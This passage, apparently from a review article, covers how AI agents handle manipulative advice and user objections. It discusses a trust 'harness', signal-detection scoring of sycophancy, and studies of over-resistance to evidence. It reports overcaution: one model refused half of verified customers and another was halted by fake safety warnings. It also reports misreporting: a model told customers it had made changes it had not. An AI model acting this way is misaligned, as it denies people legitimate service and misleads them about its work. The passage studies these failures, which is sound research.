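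The researchers compared the harness with a simple warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative, much like the reminder about intentions and incentives that Wu and colleagues tested. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with harmful advice, then with helpful advice.

| Protection | Web navigation | Purchases | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% / 83% | 22% / 92% | 41% / 98% |
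| Warning | 54% / 63% | 50% / 72% | 42% / 93% |
| Harness, threshold at the model's own success rate | 71% / 67% | 67% / 72% | 63% / 83% |
| Harness, threshold at 0.5 | 46% / 33% | 58% / 93% | 55% / 100% |
| No adviser at all | 79% | 68% | 67% |

Averaged over the three kinds of task, the harness with the researchers' threshold raised the success rate under harmful advice from 31% to 67%, while the warning raised it to 49%. But both lowered the success rate under helpful advice, from 91% to 74% with the harness and to 76% with the warning.

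The harness therefore brought agents close to the 71% success rate they achieved with no adviser. If half of all advisers are harmful, an agent succeeds 70% of the time with the harness, 62% with the warning and 61% with no protection, so it would do slightly better to ignore advice. If fewer than about a third are harmful, it does best with no protection. This calculation treats a missed bargain and a virus as equally bad, and someone who considers a virus worse has reason to accept more protection.

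A threshold of 0.5 gives a better result in the two tasks with a single decision. Since trust starts at 0.5, the harness follows advice whenever the model gives the action a value above zero. In purchases, the change raised success under harmful advice from 22% to 58%, and helpful advice worked as well as before. This is the study's best evidence that the models made useful judgments that they didn't act on. In web navigation, the same rule cut success under helpful advice from 83% to 33%, because the models undervalued good links.

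The harness can also be set so that the model's judgment hardly matters. With a threshold of 0.2, agents failed every purchase and code change under harmful advice, because a single recommendation can't lower trust below 0.25.

The harness depends on accurate value estimates. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, models rated bad moves less harshly than in the main tasks, and the warning worked better than the harness. The harness also needs more computation, whereas the summary of good play that Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok mainly saved money on checks.

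### When a user objects

Users influence agents too, by telling them they are wrong. The d′ statistic that Basta and colleagues used to score models on this comes from signal detection theory. In this theory, each objection gives the model some degree of conviction that the user is right. These convictions form one bell curve for users who are right and another for users who are wrong. The model gives way when its conviction passes a cut-off. The theory gives two measures, d′ and c:

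d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right objections that the model accepts, and F is the share of wrong ones it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is the distance between the centres of two such curves, one for right objections and one for wrong ones, and c is the position of the model's cut-off for accepting an objection, relative to the midpoint between those centres. A model with a high c is reluctant to accept any objection, right or wrong.

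When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna accepted 60.8% of right objections and 6.7% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.75 and a c of 0.60. When the researchers told it to recheck before changing an answer, it accepted 31.9% of right objections and 0.7% of wrong ones. Its c rose to 1.40, but its d′ rose only to 1.86, a change well within the margin of error.

To see what the instruction costs, suppose a model receives 1,000 wrong objections and 1,000 right ones, all from users who claim expertise.

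| Model and instruction | Wrong objections accepted | Right objections rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, ordinary | 67 | 392 | 459 |
| GPT-6 Luna, told to recheck | 7 | 681 | 688 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary | 973 | 14 | 987 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to recheck | 107 | 620 | 727 |

For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction prevents 60 false acceptances and causes 289 false rejections. It is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does about five times as much harm as a false rejection, or if wrong objections are about five times as common as right ones. For Llama, which accepted nearly everything, the same instruction reduces total mistakes.

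How often objections are wrong depends on the users. GPT-6 Luna was right on about nine in ten of the questions it answered consistently, so a user who objected at random would usually be wrong, and the instruction would help. But people who object often have a reason, so they are right more often than someone objecting at random.

Whether a model gave in when users disputed its answers did not predict whether it would take an action it wasn't allowed to take. In a second experiment, the models worked in customer support and were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the customer had passed verification. Llama made no unverified changes in 960 conversations. Four of the other six models also made none. Llama could check an authoritative record in this experiment, but not when users disputed its answers.

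The main problem with Ministral 3 8B was how it handled customers who had passed verification. It refused half of them, and in a fifth of the verified requests it told the customer it had made the change when it hadn't. Counting only unverified changes would miss this problem, because the model made them in just 1.3% of conversations without valid verification.

### When resistance goes too far

A model that resists unsupported claims may also resist good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggestions that conflicted with their answers. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them when they came from a user, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When they came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 therefore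 responded more to the quality of the source, although a test that used only users' suggestions would make Opus 5 look much more vigilant. Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept trustworthy sources.

Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave way 33 points less often, but it also accepted real evidence about 50 points less often. This trade-off is common, but it did not appear on questions about obscure people and things, where the same method reduced giving way by 42 points and increased acceptance of evidence by about 10.

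Telling an agent to be cautious can make it easier to fool, because warnings can be cheap talk too. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found that fake warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from completing 10% of legitimate tasks, and 86% when it was instructed to put caution first.

Models can calibrate their trust well when the rules are clear. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model decides how much to rely on an imperfect partner. Each scenario's costs and probabilities determine an exact best answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 5.

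Sonnet 5 usually changed how much it relied on its partners when it should have, but it often bought too much protection. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner succeeded and switch to a performance-based one if the partner failed. Sonnet 5 chose the performance-based contract after a success and a more protective one after a failure. It also bought a check in 29 of the 32 cases where the check wasn't worth its price.

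The harm from rejecting good advice depends on what the agent can do instead. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a method that stopped GPT-5.1 from accepting any wrong hints on maths problems, but also made it reject 12% of the correct ones. GPT-5.1 then solved those problems by itself, so the rejections mostly added computation rather than reducing accuracy. An agent choosing between secondhand cars it can't inspect has no way to work out the answer itself, so it may end up with the worse car if it rejects good advice.
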